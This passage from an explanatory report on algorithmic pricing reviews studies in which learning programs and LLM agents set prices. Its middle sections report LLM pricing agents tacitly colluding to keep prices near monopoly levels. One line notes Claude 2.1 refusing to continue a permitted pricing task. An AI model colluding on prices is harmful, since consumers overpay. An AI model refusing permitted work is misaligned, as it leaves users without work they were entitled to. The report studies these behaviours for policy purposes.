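One objection is that these programs learn very slowly. Calvano and colleagues counted a program as finished learning only when its preferred price in every situation had stayed the same for 100,000 periods, which is 274 years for a seller that changes its prices once a day. A seller could train the program in a simulation, but would need a good model of its customers and rivals. Competitors can also exploit such programs easily.

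Another objection is that the result depends on the design of the algorithm. Lee credits Asker, Fershtman and Pakes with showing that whether prices end up competitive can depend on whether the algorithm also learns from prices it didn't charge. If both sellers charge 1.90, each earns 0.34, but a seller that cut its price to 1.80 would earn 0.38. A program that updates only the score of 1.90 has no evidence of this until it happens to try 1.80. A program designed to take into account that people buy more at lower prices can calculate that it should cut its price without first trying 1.80. Lee also cites Abada and Lambin (2023) and den Boer and colleagues (2022), who argue that some apparent collusion arises because programs stop experimenting too soon.

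Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, tested seven standard learning algorithms in a tougher market, where the products are identical and the cheapest seller wins every customer. They ran every pairing for ten million periods. Prices ended near the competitive level in 20 of the 21 pairings without the UCB algorithm and in 5 of the 7 with it. When UCB played against itself, prices stayed close to the highest level allowed.

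The prices that result are reassuring, but they can take a long time to reach. Pairs of algorithms that learned only from their own profits typically took about 600,000 periods. At one price change per hour, that is 68 years, during which customers would overpay. Pairs that could also work out what other prices would have earned took fewer than 10,000 periods, or about a year.

### Language models as price setters

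An LLM pricing agent is a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, that sets a seller's prices based on market data and instructions. It doesn't need a long training period because it has already learned much from text, including how businesses compete. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer put two such agents in Calvano and colleagues' market.

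Each period, an agent saw its own costs, up to 100 periods of both sellers' prices, and its own sales and profits. It also saw the notes it had written to itself in the previous period, which served as its memory. The researchers told it to maximize long-run profit. They did not mention collusion, describe the demand formula or reveal that the rival was also an AI.

The researchers first checked which models could find the best price for a seller with no rivals. Only GPT-4 did so reliably. Claude 2.1 refused to continue in two of its three runs, once citing the risk of manipulating prices and taking advantage of consumers.

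The main experiment compared two versions of the agent's instructions, with 21 runs of 300 periods for each. The first included the words "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". The second encouraged risky experiments and included the words "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Prices were above the competitive level with both versions, but much higher with the first, where profits came close to the monopoly level. With the second, the average price was 1.69 and the sellers scored about 55% on the profit measure.

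Neither version contains an instruction to set high prices, so a shop owner could choose the more harmful one without realizing it. A lack of information doesn't explain the difference, because agents given the first version always answered yes when the researchers asked whether undercutting a competitor usually increases sales.

When each seller received a different version of the instructions, prices were still above the competitive level, and the seller whose instructions mentioned lower prices earned more than its rival. So in this market, a seller whose rival uses the gentler instructions has a reason to choose the more aggressive ones, which would bring prices down from their highest level, though not all the way to the competitive one.

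### Do the agents fear price wars?

Fish and colleagues also studied the agents' notes. Of 88,419 sentences about future plans, 239 mentioned a price war, and nearly all of those expressed a wish to avoid one. About 60% came from agents with the first version of the instructions.

A model's written reasoning may have little to do with its choices, so the researchers tested whether it affects prices. They restarted old runs from an early period and replaced one agent's plans with a sentence, such as one advising against drastic price cuts that could start a price war. The agent's next price rose by 0.039 on average, so the reasoning does affect prices, but the effect is small compared with the gap of 0.45 between the competitive and monopoly prices.

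The prices were also consistent with tacit collusion. When one agent raised or lowered its price, its rival tended to do the same, and this response faded over several periods. The response was stronger under the instructions that produced higher prices.

The problem persists with better models. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the first version of the instructions. The average price was 1.79, and the sellers scored about 43% on the profit measure.

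### Patience and data

Real sellers differ from each other more than these agents did. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, examined which differences matter. Their theory is the repeated game from the start of this section, in which the arrangement fails if either seller is too impatient.

They also allow for a rival that sometimes fails to notice a seller's price cut. In the earlier example, cheating gains the seller 1 today and costs it 1 in each later period if the rival notices. If the rival notices only half the time, the expected cost halves and the required discount factor rises from 0.50 to 0.67. If the rival notices only a quarter of the time, the required discount factor is 0.80.

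To test these ideas, Keppo and colleagues ran pairs of agents in the same market for up to 1,000 periods, with ten runs for each case. The agents used a small open model derived from DeepSeek-R1. The researchers told patient agents to use a discount factor of 0.95 and impatient ones to consider only the current period's profit. The table shows the results, with the loss of consumer surplus worked out from the average price:

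| The two sellers | Average price | Price lift over the competitive price | Loss of consumer surplus | Price lift with GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 1.80 | 22% | 41% | 57% |
| One patient, one impatient | 1.62 | 10% | 19% | 36% |
| Both patient, but one can't see its rival's prices | 1.58 | 7% | 13% | 42% |
| Both impatient | 1.47 | 0% | 0% | −29% |

Differences between sellers weakened collusion in every case, as the theory predicts, but didn't eliminate it. Even the 7% price increase reduces consumer surplus by an eighth. With GPT-5-mini, a more capable model, prices stayed much higher, and two patient agents charged 2.31, above the monopoly price. Keppo and colleagues ran only five rounds of each case with that model, but the results suggest collusion is less fragile than it appeared in the main experiment.

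The theory also predicts that one impatient seller will make collusion impossible, but the patient and impatient agents still charged 10% too much. The impatient agent tended to set its price a little below its rival's, and the patient agent did not undercut it in return, which avoided a price war.

In a milder change, Fish and colleagues added a sentence to the instructions saying that profit is always better sooner than later. The average price hardly moved, at 1.685 compared with 1.689 without the sentence. The agents wrote about price wars more often, perhaps because the sentence drew attention to the future. So telling an agent to care slightly less about the future may not make it compete harder, though telling it to ignore the future entirely does.

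### More sellers

Keppo and colleagues report that collusion weakens as the number of sellers rises, with price lifts of 36% for three patient sellers, 11% for four and 3% for five. But they measure all of these against 1.47, the competitive price with two sellers. Extra sellers lower the competitive price, so this understates how much customers overpay. The corrected figures are:

| Sellers | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Agents' price | Price lift |
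|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 1.80 | 22% |
| 3 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 46% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 1.63 | 23% |
| 5 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 1.51 | 15% |

Three agents charged the full monopoly price. Four agents raised prices about as much as two did but took nearly three times as long to settle. Five agents did not settle within 1,000 periods, and the table shows the lowest of their final prices. More sellers make collusion harder, but even five agents kept prices well above the competitive level.

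Pairing an LLM agent with a Q-learning program kept prices lower. The two never settled on a stable high price, and prices ended 2% to 8% above the competitive level. The LLM agent repeatedly held its price up to invite cooperation, but the Q-learning program didn't respond, so the agent cut its price. Pairing a larger language model with a smaller one had almost no effect, and prices ended 21% above the competitive level.

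### Telling the agents not to collude

When Keppo and colleagues also added an instruction to avoid collusion, two patient GPT-5-mini agents charged 1.04, barely above cost, instead of 2.31. This would be hard to use as a remedy because few sellers would choose an instruction that left them with only about a tenth of the competitive profit, and outsiders couldn't easily check who used it.

Instructing AI agents not to collude may not work in every setting. Lee describes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) in which pairs of LLM agents decided how much to produce instead of what to charge. Banning collusion in the instructions didn't reduce it, but an external system that enforced the ban did.

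Neves and Bussmann (2026), in *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs*, ran two-seller simulations in English and Portuguese and found that even the choice of language affected the outcome.

### What the agent sees

Bichler and colleagues argue that how a seller sets up its agent can matter more than which model it uses. They compared two set-ups in the market with identical products. In the first, as in Fish and colleagues' experiment, the agent sets a price every period after reading the full history of its own and its rival's prices. In the second, the agent acts only once every 25 or 50 periods. It reads a summary of its own results, without the rival's prices, and gives a list of prices with a probability for each. The seller's software draws prices from this list until the next update. The second set-up is much cheaper because it needs far fewer calls to the model.

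Consumers kept 15% of the total surplus when two agents of the first kind met, and 95% when two of the second kind met.

To find out why, the researchers returned to the market with differentiated products and changed one feature at a time. Prices stayed at the monopoly level when the agent gave probabilities instead of a single price. Hiding the rival's prices roughly halved the gap between the agents' price and the competitive price, as did replacing the full history with a summary. Doing both reduced the gap further, and the cheaper set-up as a whole left only 13% of it. Each case had only five runs, and results varied a lot from run to run, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

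The agents' notes fit this explanation. Agents that saw the full history and the rival's prices nearly always wrote about the rival. Agents that saw summaries and no rival prices wrote about which prices had led to sales. These agents raise or lower their prices based on what has worked, and when products are identical, sellers win sales by charging slightly less than their rivals.

Sellers may have good reasons to choose either set-up. Over 2,000 periods against four standard learning algorithms, the kind of agent that charges less earned 71% to 72% of the industry's profit by finding lower prices faster than its rivals. Consumers kept 72% to 84% of the surplus in those markets. So a seller can profit from an LLM agent that keeps prices fairly low. The risk of high prices arises when all the sellers adopt agents that watch each other closely.

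Hiding rivals' prices doesn't always protect buyers, though. Bichler and colleagues also paired an agent of the first kind with one that gave probabilities every period from summaries. When both could see each other's prices, the first agent held the highest price allowed, 0.36, and its rival sometimes went one step below it. The rival took 66% of the profit, and the market price averaged 0.356. When the rival couldn't see prices, the average fell to 0.26, still more than twice the competitive level of about 0.11, because the rival had learned from its own sales that high prices worked. These were single runs, so they show that this can happen but give little evidence of how often.

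### Different models in one market

Lee's experiment tests whether sellers still collude when they use different companies' models. Four sellers competed for 200 periods in a larger version of Calvano and colleagues' market, with 20 runs of each of 11 combinations. Lee used the cheapest models from four providers and kept their reasoning to a minimum.

When all four sellers used the same model, Claude scored 79% on the usual profit measure of collusion, Gemini 72%, DeepSeek 24% and GPT about zero. GPT's score is misleading because consumers were worse off than under a monopoly. Its agents charged more than the monopoly price and lost so many customers that their extra profit disappeared.

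The effect of mixing models on collusion depended on which models were included. Markets that included Gemini, which started with the highest prices, were more collusive than the single-model markets they were built from, while markets that included Claude were less collusive because Claude started lower and cut its prices when its rivals did. Only a market with one seller using each model was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market.

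The seller that holds the price up doesn't get most of the benefit. In mixed markets, DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Gemini kept the price high while its rivals charged a few cents less. Once the market had settled, Gemini responded to a new price cut only about one time in five. This doesn't fit the theory of tacit collusion well, since in that theory sellers keep prices high because they expect rivals to punish price cuts. Lee compares the pattern to price leadership, where one seller sets a high price and the others profit by staying just below it, but buyers pay too much in both cases.

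Keppo and colleagues' finding that differences between sellers weaken collusion is compatible with Lee's result. They gave the sellers different goals and information, whereas Lee varied the model and kept the instructions and data the same. Mixing models helps buyers only if it brings in a seller that is likely to cut prices.

### One model for everyone

Two sellers who use the same model share its errors. Jo and colleagues found that shared errors hurt consumers even when the algorithms only predict what customers will pay. In *Collusive Pricing Under LLM*, Cao and Hu (2026) study a model that recommends prices to both sellers and is then retrained. The model has some tendency to recommend high prices, and "output fidelity" is their term for how closely its recommendations follow that tendency.

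A simplified example shows how sharing a pricing model can lead to collusion. Suppose two sellers use the same model and can each charge a high or a low price. If both charge the high price, each earns 1, and if both charge the low price, each earns 0.75. If their prices differ, the cheaper seller earns 1.5 and the other earns nothing. Before each period, the model favors one of the prices, and it recommends that price to each seller 95% of the time. Retraining then shifts the model toward whichever recommendation earned more.

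The model can settle on high or low prices, depending on how often it leans toward the high price at the start. If it leans high half the time, a seller with a high recommendation usually has a rival with one too, so it earns 0.91 on average, while a seller with a low recommendation earns 0.82. Retraining therefore makes the model recommend high prices more often. If it starts by leaning high only 10% of the time, sellers earn 0.66 with a high recommendation and 0.79 with a low one, so retraining makes it recommend low prices more often.

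If the recommendations match the lean only 80% of the time, a low price earns more whatever the starting point, and the model moves toward competitive pricing. If they always match, both sellers get the same advice every time. The high price then earns 1 and the low price 0.75, so the model ends up always recommending the high price.

Cao and Hu prove a general version of this. Below a critical level of output fidelity, prices always end up competitive, and above it they can end up either competitive or collusive. Even when prices are collusive, the model occasionally recommends a low one, which would make the collusion harder for an outsider to recognize. Retraining the model less often makes collusion more likely to persist, because each round uses more data and a run of unusual results is less likely to return the market to competition.

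The result is troubling because a careful company might choose the settings that raise output fidelity without intending to raise prices. Sellers want consistent, reproducible answers from their software, and retraining is expensive. However, the model leaves out other information sellers give their agents, such as their costs and sales targets. The more these differ, the less often two sellers will get the same advice.

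## What happened to prices where sellers adopted algorithms?

Actual prices are harder to interpret than simulated ones. Sellers in the simulations followed their algorithms, but real sellers decide whether to install pricing software and how far to trust it. They seldom announce that they use it, and those that adopt it may differ from their rivals in other ways that affect prices. If prices rise after adoption, the cause could be collusion or more accurate estimates of demand.

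### German gas stations

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) examines gas stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. German law makes fuel prices public, so both the researchers and the software could track them closely.

The researchers didn't know which stations had bought the software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in behavior. Two of them, Clark and Ershov (2023), explain the method in an article with the same title. The method uses four measures: how often a station changes its price each day, how fast it responds to rivals, and how strongly it responds to crude oil prices and to local weather. For each measure, a statistical test finds the week with the sharpest break, such as a jump from four price changes a day to nine. If the breaks in at least two measures fall within four weeks of each other, the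 station counts as an adopter. About 20% of stations did, and most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017, when the software went on sale.

A station might buy the software when its margin (the gap between its price and its costs) was about to rise anyway, for example because a rival was closing. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. A brand's headquarters may subsidize new software for all its stations, and that decision shouldn't depend on conditions at one station. The method would still give misleading results if the brands that pushed the software also changed something else that raised margins.

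By this method, adoption raised margins by roughly 15% on average. Stations with no rivals in their local market saw no increase, which counts against the idea that the software simply forecast demand better, since those stations would profit from better forecasts too. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them had adopted, by almost 40% compared with markets where none had.

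Margins are a small part of the price of fuel. If a station charges €1.40 a liter and keeps 8 cents, a 40% increase in its margin adds 3.2 cents a liter, or €1.60 for a 50-liter tank.

The need for every station to adopt fits tacit collusion, because software that immediately matches price cuts removes the reason to undercut only if every rival has it. If station B's manager checks prices once a day, station A can still profit from undercutting. Clark and Ershov report that where all stations had adopted, a station became more likely to cut its price immediately after a rival did, but no more likely to follow a price increase. This result is partly built into the method, because a faster response to rivals was one of the signs used to identify adopters, but that doesn't explain why the stations sped up only for cuts.

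The sizes of these effects are less certain than the pattern. A 2020 draft by Assad and colleagues put the average increase at 9%. In markets with two stations, it found no change when one had adopted an algorithm and a 28% increase when both had. The researchers couldn't see which company's software a station used. Two stations with the same supplier might be getting coordinated advice, while two with different suppliers would have to reach high prices by learning from each other's behavior. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive conduct by any fuel brand or software company.

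### A faster seller can raise prices without colluding

*Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2023) describes another way for algorithms to raise prices. It requires only that one seller can change its price faster than its rival, and does not depend on threats or patience.

In the earlier example of a street with two shops, with uniform prices and no costs, each shop charges 1 if both choose their prices at the same time. Now suppose A has software that spots any change in B's price and immediately sets A's most profitable response, (1 + *b*)/2, while B can change its price only once a week. If B cuts its price by 0.10, A cuts by 0.05 straight away, so B wins only half the customers it would have won if A's price had stayed the same. Price cuts are now less rewarding for B, and it loses fewer customers when it raises its price. B's most profitable price rises to 1.50, and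 A responds with 1.25.

| | B's price | A's price | B's profit | A's profit | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both set prices at the same time | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.75 |
| A reacts faster | 1.50 | 1.25 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 1.39 |

Each shop is maximizing its current profit, so this isn't collusion, but consumers lose a fifth of their surplus. B wouldn't want to change its price as fast as A, even if the software were free, because neither shop could then react first and B's profit would fall back to 0.50. The gap in speed could therefore last.

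In the earlier case where only A personalized its prices, A also moved second, but B responded by cutting its price from 1 to 0.5. B had to defend itself because A could make a separate offer to each customer, and so take B's customers without charging its own customers less. When A has a single price, every cut applies to all its customers, so A prefers to raise its price when B does.

Brookings' *Are online prices higher because of pricing algorithms?* finds differences in pricing speed in hourly prices of over-the-counter drugs at five large online retailers, including Amazon and Walmart.com. Each retailer changes its prices at regular intervals, but the intervals differ between retailers, and some retailers respond to rivals automatically. These patterns fit the model, which also predicts that sellers of similar products will charge different prices. But the data don't include a comparable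 market without algorithms, so the estimate of how much prices rise comes from the model.

In a letter to the UK's competition authority, MacKay and Brown stress that its report looked at algorithms mainly as a risk factor for collusion. They argue that prices can also rise when sellers simply follow their short-run interest. Speed alone doesn't seem to explain the German results, though. If it did, we would expect higher margins where only one of two stations had the software, but Assad and colleagues found no increase in those markets.

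### Cutting prices, then resetting them

Software also lowered prices in at least one setting. Leon Musolff's *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* uses an event study to track prices before and after online sellers started using repricing tools. These sellers cut their prices by 17%, and the market price fell by about 10%. A typical tool undercuts the cheapest rival, so a seller that used to check prices occasionally now checks them constantly.

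Sellers don't earn much from a price war, and the companies that make the tools developed a way to end one. Under a "resetting" strategy, a seller's software regularly raises its price to try to get rivals to follow. Suppose two sellers undercut each other in small steps from $24 to $16. One then jumps back to $24, the other's software moves to just below $24, and the undercutting starts again. At any one moment the two sellers appear to be competing hard, but the average price over the cycle is $20.

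In markets with fewer than six serious competitors, prices eventually rose by 11.4% after a seller adopted a price-resetting strategy, and competitors' prices rose by as much. With more competitors, a seller that resets its price is presumably more likely to find that some rival hasn't followed. If one market went through both the initial fall in prices and this rise, a price of $100 would drop to about $90 and then climb to about $101. The two figures come from different sets of markets, so this is only an illustration, but it suggests that a study that ended after the fall would have concluded that repricing software helps consumers.

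Musolff found that the price cycles best fit a model in which sellers choose their software strategically and let it set their prices. In that model, the average price over a cycle equals the monopoly price. Cycles were still fairly rare in the data, even among products where at least one seller used a repricing tool, but the model implies they could become much more common if the tools stay as they are.

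A resetting strategy is better evidence of motive than the German study provides, because it only makes sense as an attempt to get rivals to raise their prices, even though it needs no agreement between sellers. Nobody outside the software companies knows whether the German gas stations' algorithms were built to discourage price cuts.

### Algorithms that bid less for advertising

The algorithms discussed so far chose only prices. Sellers on Amazon also bid for advertising, and Zhao and Berman (2025) argue in *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* that collusion can benefit buyers when algorithms choose both prices and bids.

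When a shopper searches for "humidifiers for bedroom", Amazon shows sponsored products among the ordinary results. Sellers bid for these places and pay each time a shopper clicks. The places are worth most when shoppers find searching tiresome and consider only the first few products. Sellers then bid a lot and include the cost of advertising in their prices.

Suppose a humidifier costs $10 to supply and competition leaves sellers a margin of $5. Each click costs 40 cents and one click in ten leads to a sale, so advertising costs $4 per sale and the price is $19. The advertising mostly decides which seller comes first on the page. If the sellers could agree, they would bid almost nothing and keep the money. In Zhao and Berman's simulations, Q-learning programs that set both prices and bids learn to do something similar without an agreement. If bids fall to 10 cents, advertising costs $1 per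 sale. Even if the programs also learn to raise the margin from $5 to $6, the price falls from $19 to $17.

If shoppers look through many products, the top places matter less, so sellers spend less on advertising to win them. Suppose advertising costs only $1 per sale at first and the price is $16. If the sellers' programs coordinate, lower bids might save 75 cents per sale, but the programs' higher margin adds $1, and the price rises to $16.25. Coordination can therefore help or hurt buyers, depending on how much sellers were spending on advertising before.

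Zhao and Berman found that prices on Amazon were lower where algorithms were common and searching was hard for shoppers, as the simulations had predicted. Their data came from more than 2,000 product searches and covered about 2 million products, with more than a million observations a day. They estimated how hard searching was from how a product's sales change when it moves up or down the page, and how common algorithms were in each product category from how closely sellers' prices moved together.

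That result is a pattern across product searches, so it is weaker evidence than a comparison of the same sellers before and after they adopt. The index of algorithm use may also partly reflect shared changes in costs, which can make sellers' prices move together. The claim that prices end up below the competitive level comes from the simulations, where "competitive" means what fully informed rivals would charge. Real sellers who set prices and bids by hand may have been charging more or less than that.

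Amazon earns less from advertising when bids fall, but it also takes a commission on every sale, and lower prices bring more sales. In the model, the platform can gain overall if search costs are high enough. Raising the minimum bid wouldn't recover the lost advertising revenue, because the algorithms would then bid even less aggressively. Raising the commission would recover some of it, and buyers and sellers would still be better off than without the algorithms.

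### Apartment rents

The largest study of prices set with shared software, Calder-Wang and Kim's *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (2026), covers American apartment buildings. It uses annual rents and occupancy rates from 2005 to 2019 in the 50 largest metropolitan areas they had data for. By 2019 the data covered 37,216 buildings with 7.2 million apartments. Calder-Wang and Kim identified the buildings that used pricing software from old conference surveys, the software companies' announcements of new customers and landlords' posts on social media. These sources let them name the software and the year of adoption, which wasn't possible in the German study.

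The two dominant products were YieldStar, made by RealPage, and Lease Rent Options (LRO), which RealPage bought in December 2017. The software recommends a rent for each type of apartment, based partly on data from other landlords. By 2019, about a third of the apartments in the data were in buildings that used such software, and the 20 largest management companies all used it.

Calder-Wang and Kim try to distinguish two possible effects of the software. It might help landlords respond faster to changes in demand, which would lower rents and vacancies in a recession and raise both in a boom. Or it might recommend the rents that are best for its users as a group, which would raise rents and vacancies at all times.

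They compared buildings that had adopted with others of similar quality in the same city. The last column shows how much coordination would add to rents, according to the test described below:

| Year | Apartments using the software | Adopters' rents, compared with similar buildings | Adopters' occupancy, in percentage points | Estimated effect of coordination on rents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 10% | −3.7% | +0.4 | +0.8% |
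| 2012 | 27% | +0.7% | −0.5 | +0.8% |
| 2015 | 30% | +2.7% | −0.7 | +1.3% |
| 2018 | 33% | +2.0% | −0.5 | +1.4% |

In 2009, during the recession, adopters charged lower rents than their neighbors. Coordination alone can't explain the lower rents, so the software must have helped landlords respond to falling demand. The estimated gain in occupancy that year is smaller than its margin of error, so it is much less certain than the reduction in rents.

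Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that landlords without the software were slow both to lower rents and to raise them. Their markups were about 50% above the most profitable level from 2009 to 2011, and almost 30% below it from 2016 to 2019. Renters in a boom had been benefiting from landlords who didn't realize how much they could charge, and better prediction took that benefit away even where landlords didn't coordinate. The software was also used in more apartments when it raised rents (a third) than when it lowered them (a tenth).

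### Coordination or better timing?

In a boom, both explanations predict higher rents and more empty apartments, so Calder-Wang and Kim needed other evidence of coordination. They first compared neighborhoods. If the software only tracked demand, rents and occupancy in the buildings that use it should rise or fall together as more of the neighborhood adopts it. But in buildings using YieldStar, each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of nearby apartments on YieldStar went with 0.4% higher rents and 0.4 points lower occupancy. For LRO, rents were 0.7% higher and occupancy 0.6 points lower. Nearby use of the other company's software made no clear difference at the neighborhood level.

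Harrington (2024) proposes a similar comparison to test whether firms coordinated their decisions to adopt a third party's algorithm. The average price among adopters should rise with the number of adopters if the firms coordinated, but not if they decided independently. The rent pattern resembles the one expected under coordination. But buildings in neighborhoods where many buildings use the software could also have higher costs, which would raise their rents and leave more apartments empty without any coordination. The higher rents and lower occupancy almost cancel out in a landlord's income, so a landlord gained only if an empty apartment saved money or could be let on better terms later.

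The main test compares the costs implied by two theories of pricing. Suppose two buildings cost the same to run, but one has no neighbors on the same software and charges $1,800, while the other is surrounded by such neighbors and charges $1,830. From data on how renters choose apartments, a researcher can calculate that a landlord acting alone would add about $550 to its costs in either place. If both landlords act alone, their costs must be $1,250 and $1,280, which would mean that having neighbors on the same software somehow makes a building more expensive to run. If landlords on the same software price as a group, the second building's markup is $580, and both buildings cost $1,250. The second theory fits better because it doesn't require costs to be higher where neighbors use the same software.

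Calder-Wang and Kim ran a far more detailed version of this test on ten cities. For the years before the merger, joint pricing fit the data better than separate pricing among YieldStar users and among LRO users. They found no clear evidence that the two groups coordinated with each other. This pattern fits coordination through the software and makes some other explanations less likely, such as a general habit of high pricing among big landlords. It also differs from the simulations, where separate algorithms reached high prices together.

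One natural experiment, by contrast, showed no sign of joint pricing. When RealPage, which owned YieldStar, bought LRO, some cities went from two competing systems to one owner, while in others YieldStar was already dominant. If common ownership led to joint pricing, rents should have risen more in the first group, but they didn't. Calder-Wang and Kim think this is because RealPage kept the two systems and their data separate, and they cite statements by RealPage and the US Justice Department to that effect. They accept that the result is also consistent with no coordination at all.

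### How much did coordination add?

In 2019, joint pricing raised rent by an average of about $25 a month, or 1.4%, in apartments whose landlords used the software. Across the 4.2 million apartments that use it nationally, that is about $105 million a month, or $1.26 billion a year. The study gives $1.5 billion, which doesn't match its monthly figure. If the two systems had been fully merged, the estimate would be $53 a month per apartment.

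The figure is small because most renters who leave a building don't move to one with the same software. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that 79 out of 100 choose a rental outside the large professionally managed buildings in their data. Suppose 4 of the 100 move to a building on the same software, and each is worth $550 a month to the new landlord. Landlords who price as a group would count that income as their own when setting rents, which would raise the most profitable markup by about $23. So landlords can't raise rents much by pricing together unless the software covers a much larger share of the market.

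Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol, in an argument published on PYMNTS, a business news site, attribute the small number to the lack of empty apartments. A nearly full building can't take in many tenants who leave a rival, so coordinating with that rival is worth little. They also point out that a landlord may leave an apartment empty for a while in case demand turns out to be strong, so some of the vacancies in buildings that use the software may reflect careful planning.

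The estimate could also be too low, because it leaves out the other landlords, who can charge more when their rivals do. The data also list each building's manager as of 2019, so some buildings count as adopters before they had the software, which makes coordination harder to detect. The White House's *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) likewise tries to isolate the effect of coordination. Such an estimate measures what renters lose from coordination, but it can't show whether the software leaves them better or worse off overall, because it leaves out the lower rents in a recession.

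The study can't show how joint pricing came about. Someone may have written it into the software, the software may have learned it, or it might be a mistake. A program that ignores rivals when it estimates how renters respond to a higher rent will tend to recommend rents that are too high, and if many landlords use it, they will all overcharge together. Calder-Wang and Kim say their results can't settle whether anyone broke the law, as lawsuits over rent software have alleged.

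Landlords who pool their data may also charge more because they learn more about the market, without colluding. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, are trying to separate this effect from collusion. They work out which costs could explain the observed rents if each landlord acted alone, whatever information it had. Rents that no plausible cost could explain would be evidence of collusion. Some of the $25 may come from better information, and that part would remain if the coordination stopped.

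### When people overrule the software

All these effects depend on sellers following the software's recommendations. According to the software companies, most businesses that use AI pricing tools like the German ones let them run without human intervention. Apartment managers reportedly accept 80% to 90% of the rents that RealPage suggests.

People may be less willing to follow a pricing algorithm when they can see what a rival's algorithm is doing. In the laboratory experiment *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), participants could hand their pricing over to an algorithm that colludes when it plays against itself. Prices in the first round were higher in markets where participants could delegate fully than in the others. They fell in later rounds because participants repeatedly overrode the algorithm or undercut rivals who were using it, which discouraged adoption. The researchers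 found only limited evidence that the option to use the algorithm led to collusion. They suggest treating this as a lower bound, since real companies would adopt such software more readily if they believed it was profitable.

Gas station margins rose only where every competing station used pricing software. A single manager who still set prices by hand seems to have been enough to keep a small market competitive by undercutting the software.

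## What can buyers and lawmakers do to move the gains toward consumers?

Buyers can sometimes choose what a seller learns about them and how many of its rivals they ask for a price, but they can't choose how it sets its prices. Lawmakers can influence both choices, and they can also forbid some kinds of pricing.

### Telling one seller and not the other

*Voluntary Disclosure and Personalized Pricing* (Ali, Lewis and Vasserman, 2019) studies markets where customers control their own data and can prove whatever they choose to reveal. When there are two sellers, customers can use this control to make them compete harder.

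Suppose the sellers on the same evenly populated street know nothing at first. Each customer can send each seller either proof of their address or nothing, and neither seller sees what the other receives. In the outcome Ali and colleagues describe, customers in the middle half of the street show their address to both sellers, while customers in the quarter nearest each seller show it only to the other seller.

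When B learns that a customer lives close to A, it can compete only by charging its lowest price, which is its cost of 0. A receives no information from this customer and concludes that they live in the quarter nearest to A. A has to set one price for all these silent customers, knowing that B has offered each of them a price of 0. At a price of *p*, those to the left of (1 − *p*)/2 buy from A, so A earns *p*(1 − *p*)/2, which is highest at *p* = 0.5. At that price, A sells to everyone up to 0.25, which is exactly the group that stayed silent.

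A customer at 0.1 therefore pays 0.5, compared with 0.8 if A knew their address and 1 under uniform pricing. A customer at 0.4 shows both sellers their address and pays 0.2.

| What sellers know | Average price | Highest price | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (uniform prices) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.75 |
| Every address | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.25 |
| What customers choose to show, address or nothing | 0.38 | 0.50 | 2.38 |
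| What customers choose to show, including a stretch of the street | 0.33 | 0.50 | 2.42 |

In the last row, customers can prove which stretch they live in without giving their exact address. The stretches get shorter toward the middle, and everyone in a stretch pays the price that suits its least loyal member.

Control over their data helps customers most where personalized pricing hurt the loyal ones. When most people lived near the middle of the street, the most devoted customers paid 1 under personalized pricing, twice the uniform price of 0.50. If customers control their data, those in the third of the street nearest each end stay silent and pay 0.33, and everyone else pays less. Ali and colleagues prove that every customer does better with this control than under uniform pricing whenever tastes are symmetric and log-concave, the property that Rhodes and Zhou also relied on.

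### The limits of consumers' control

The arrangement is fragile because customers near A gain nothing individually by sending B their address. A can't see what B receives, so a customer at 0.1 pays A 0.5 whether or not they send it. But A charges only 0.5 because it expects them to send it. If proving an address took any trouble, the people nearest A would skip it, B would have no reason to make them a low offer, and A could charge more. Software that sent the proof by default would solve this problem.

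In another stable outcome, sellers treat silence as a sign of the strongest possible loyalty, and everyone reveals everything. Prices are then the same as if sellers had known every address from the start. Ali and colleagues conclude that customers need some coordination to reach the better outcome.

Giving customers control over their data helps them less when there is only one seller. Suppose customers' values for a product are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and each customer can either prove their exact value or say nothing. The seller charges anyone who reveals their value that full amount, so everyone who values the product at more than the anonymous price stays silent. That price never falls below 0.50, which is what the seller would charge if nobody could reveal their value. No customer gains from the option to reveal, and if the seller assumes that anyone who stays silent has the highest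 value, all customers can lose their entire gain from buying.

If customers can prove a range instead, both they and the seller gain. Customers in the upper half prove that their value is between 0.5 and 1, those in the next quarter that it is between 0.25 and 0.5, and so on. The seller's best price in each group is the lowest value in it. Consumer surplus rises from 0.125 to 0.167 and profit from 0.25 to 0.33.

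Ali and colleagues read this as a warning about privacy rules that only let people choose whether to be tracked. That choice is enough where sellers compete, provided customers can make it separately for each seller, but not where there is only one seller. It presumably also isn't enough for customers who find only one product worth buying, since revealing their tastes to a rival doesn't bring them a useful offer.

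Separate choices matter because an all-or-nothing choice can harm customers. In the marketplace that Liu and colleagues study, customers decide whether the platform's tool may identify them to the sellers that use it. If everyone was already buying, this choice can raise the price for anonymous customers and leave customers worse off. This is probably because those who stay anonymous tend to strongly prefer one seller, so sellers risk little by charging them more. Liu and colleagues suggest capping the anonymous price at its level without data, so that everyone could keep buying at the old price. A regulator would have to know that level, which would become harder to estimate each year.

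### Why personal prices are hard to compare

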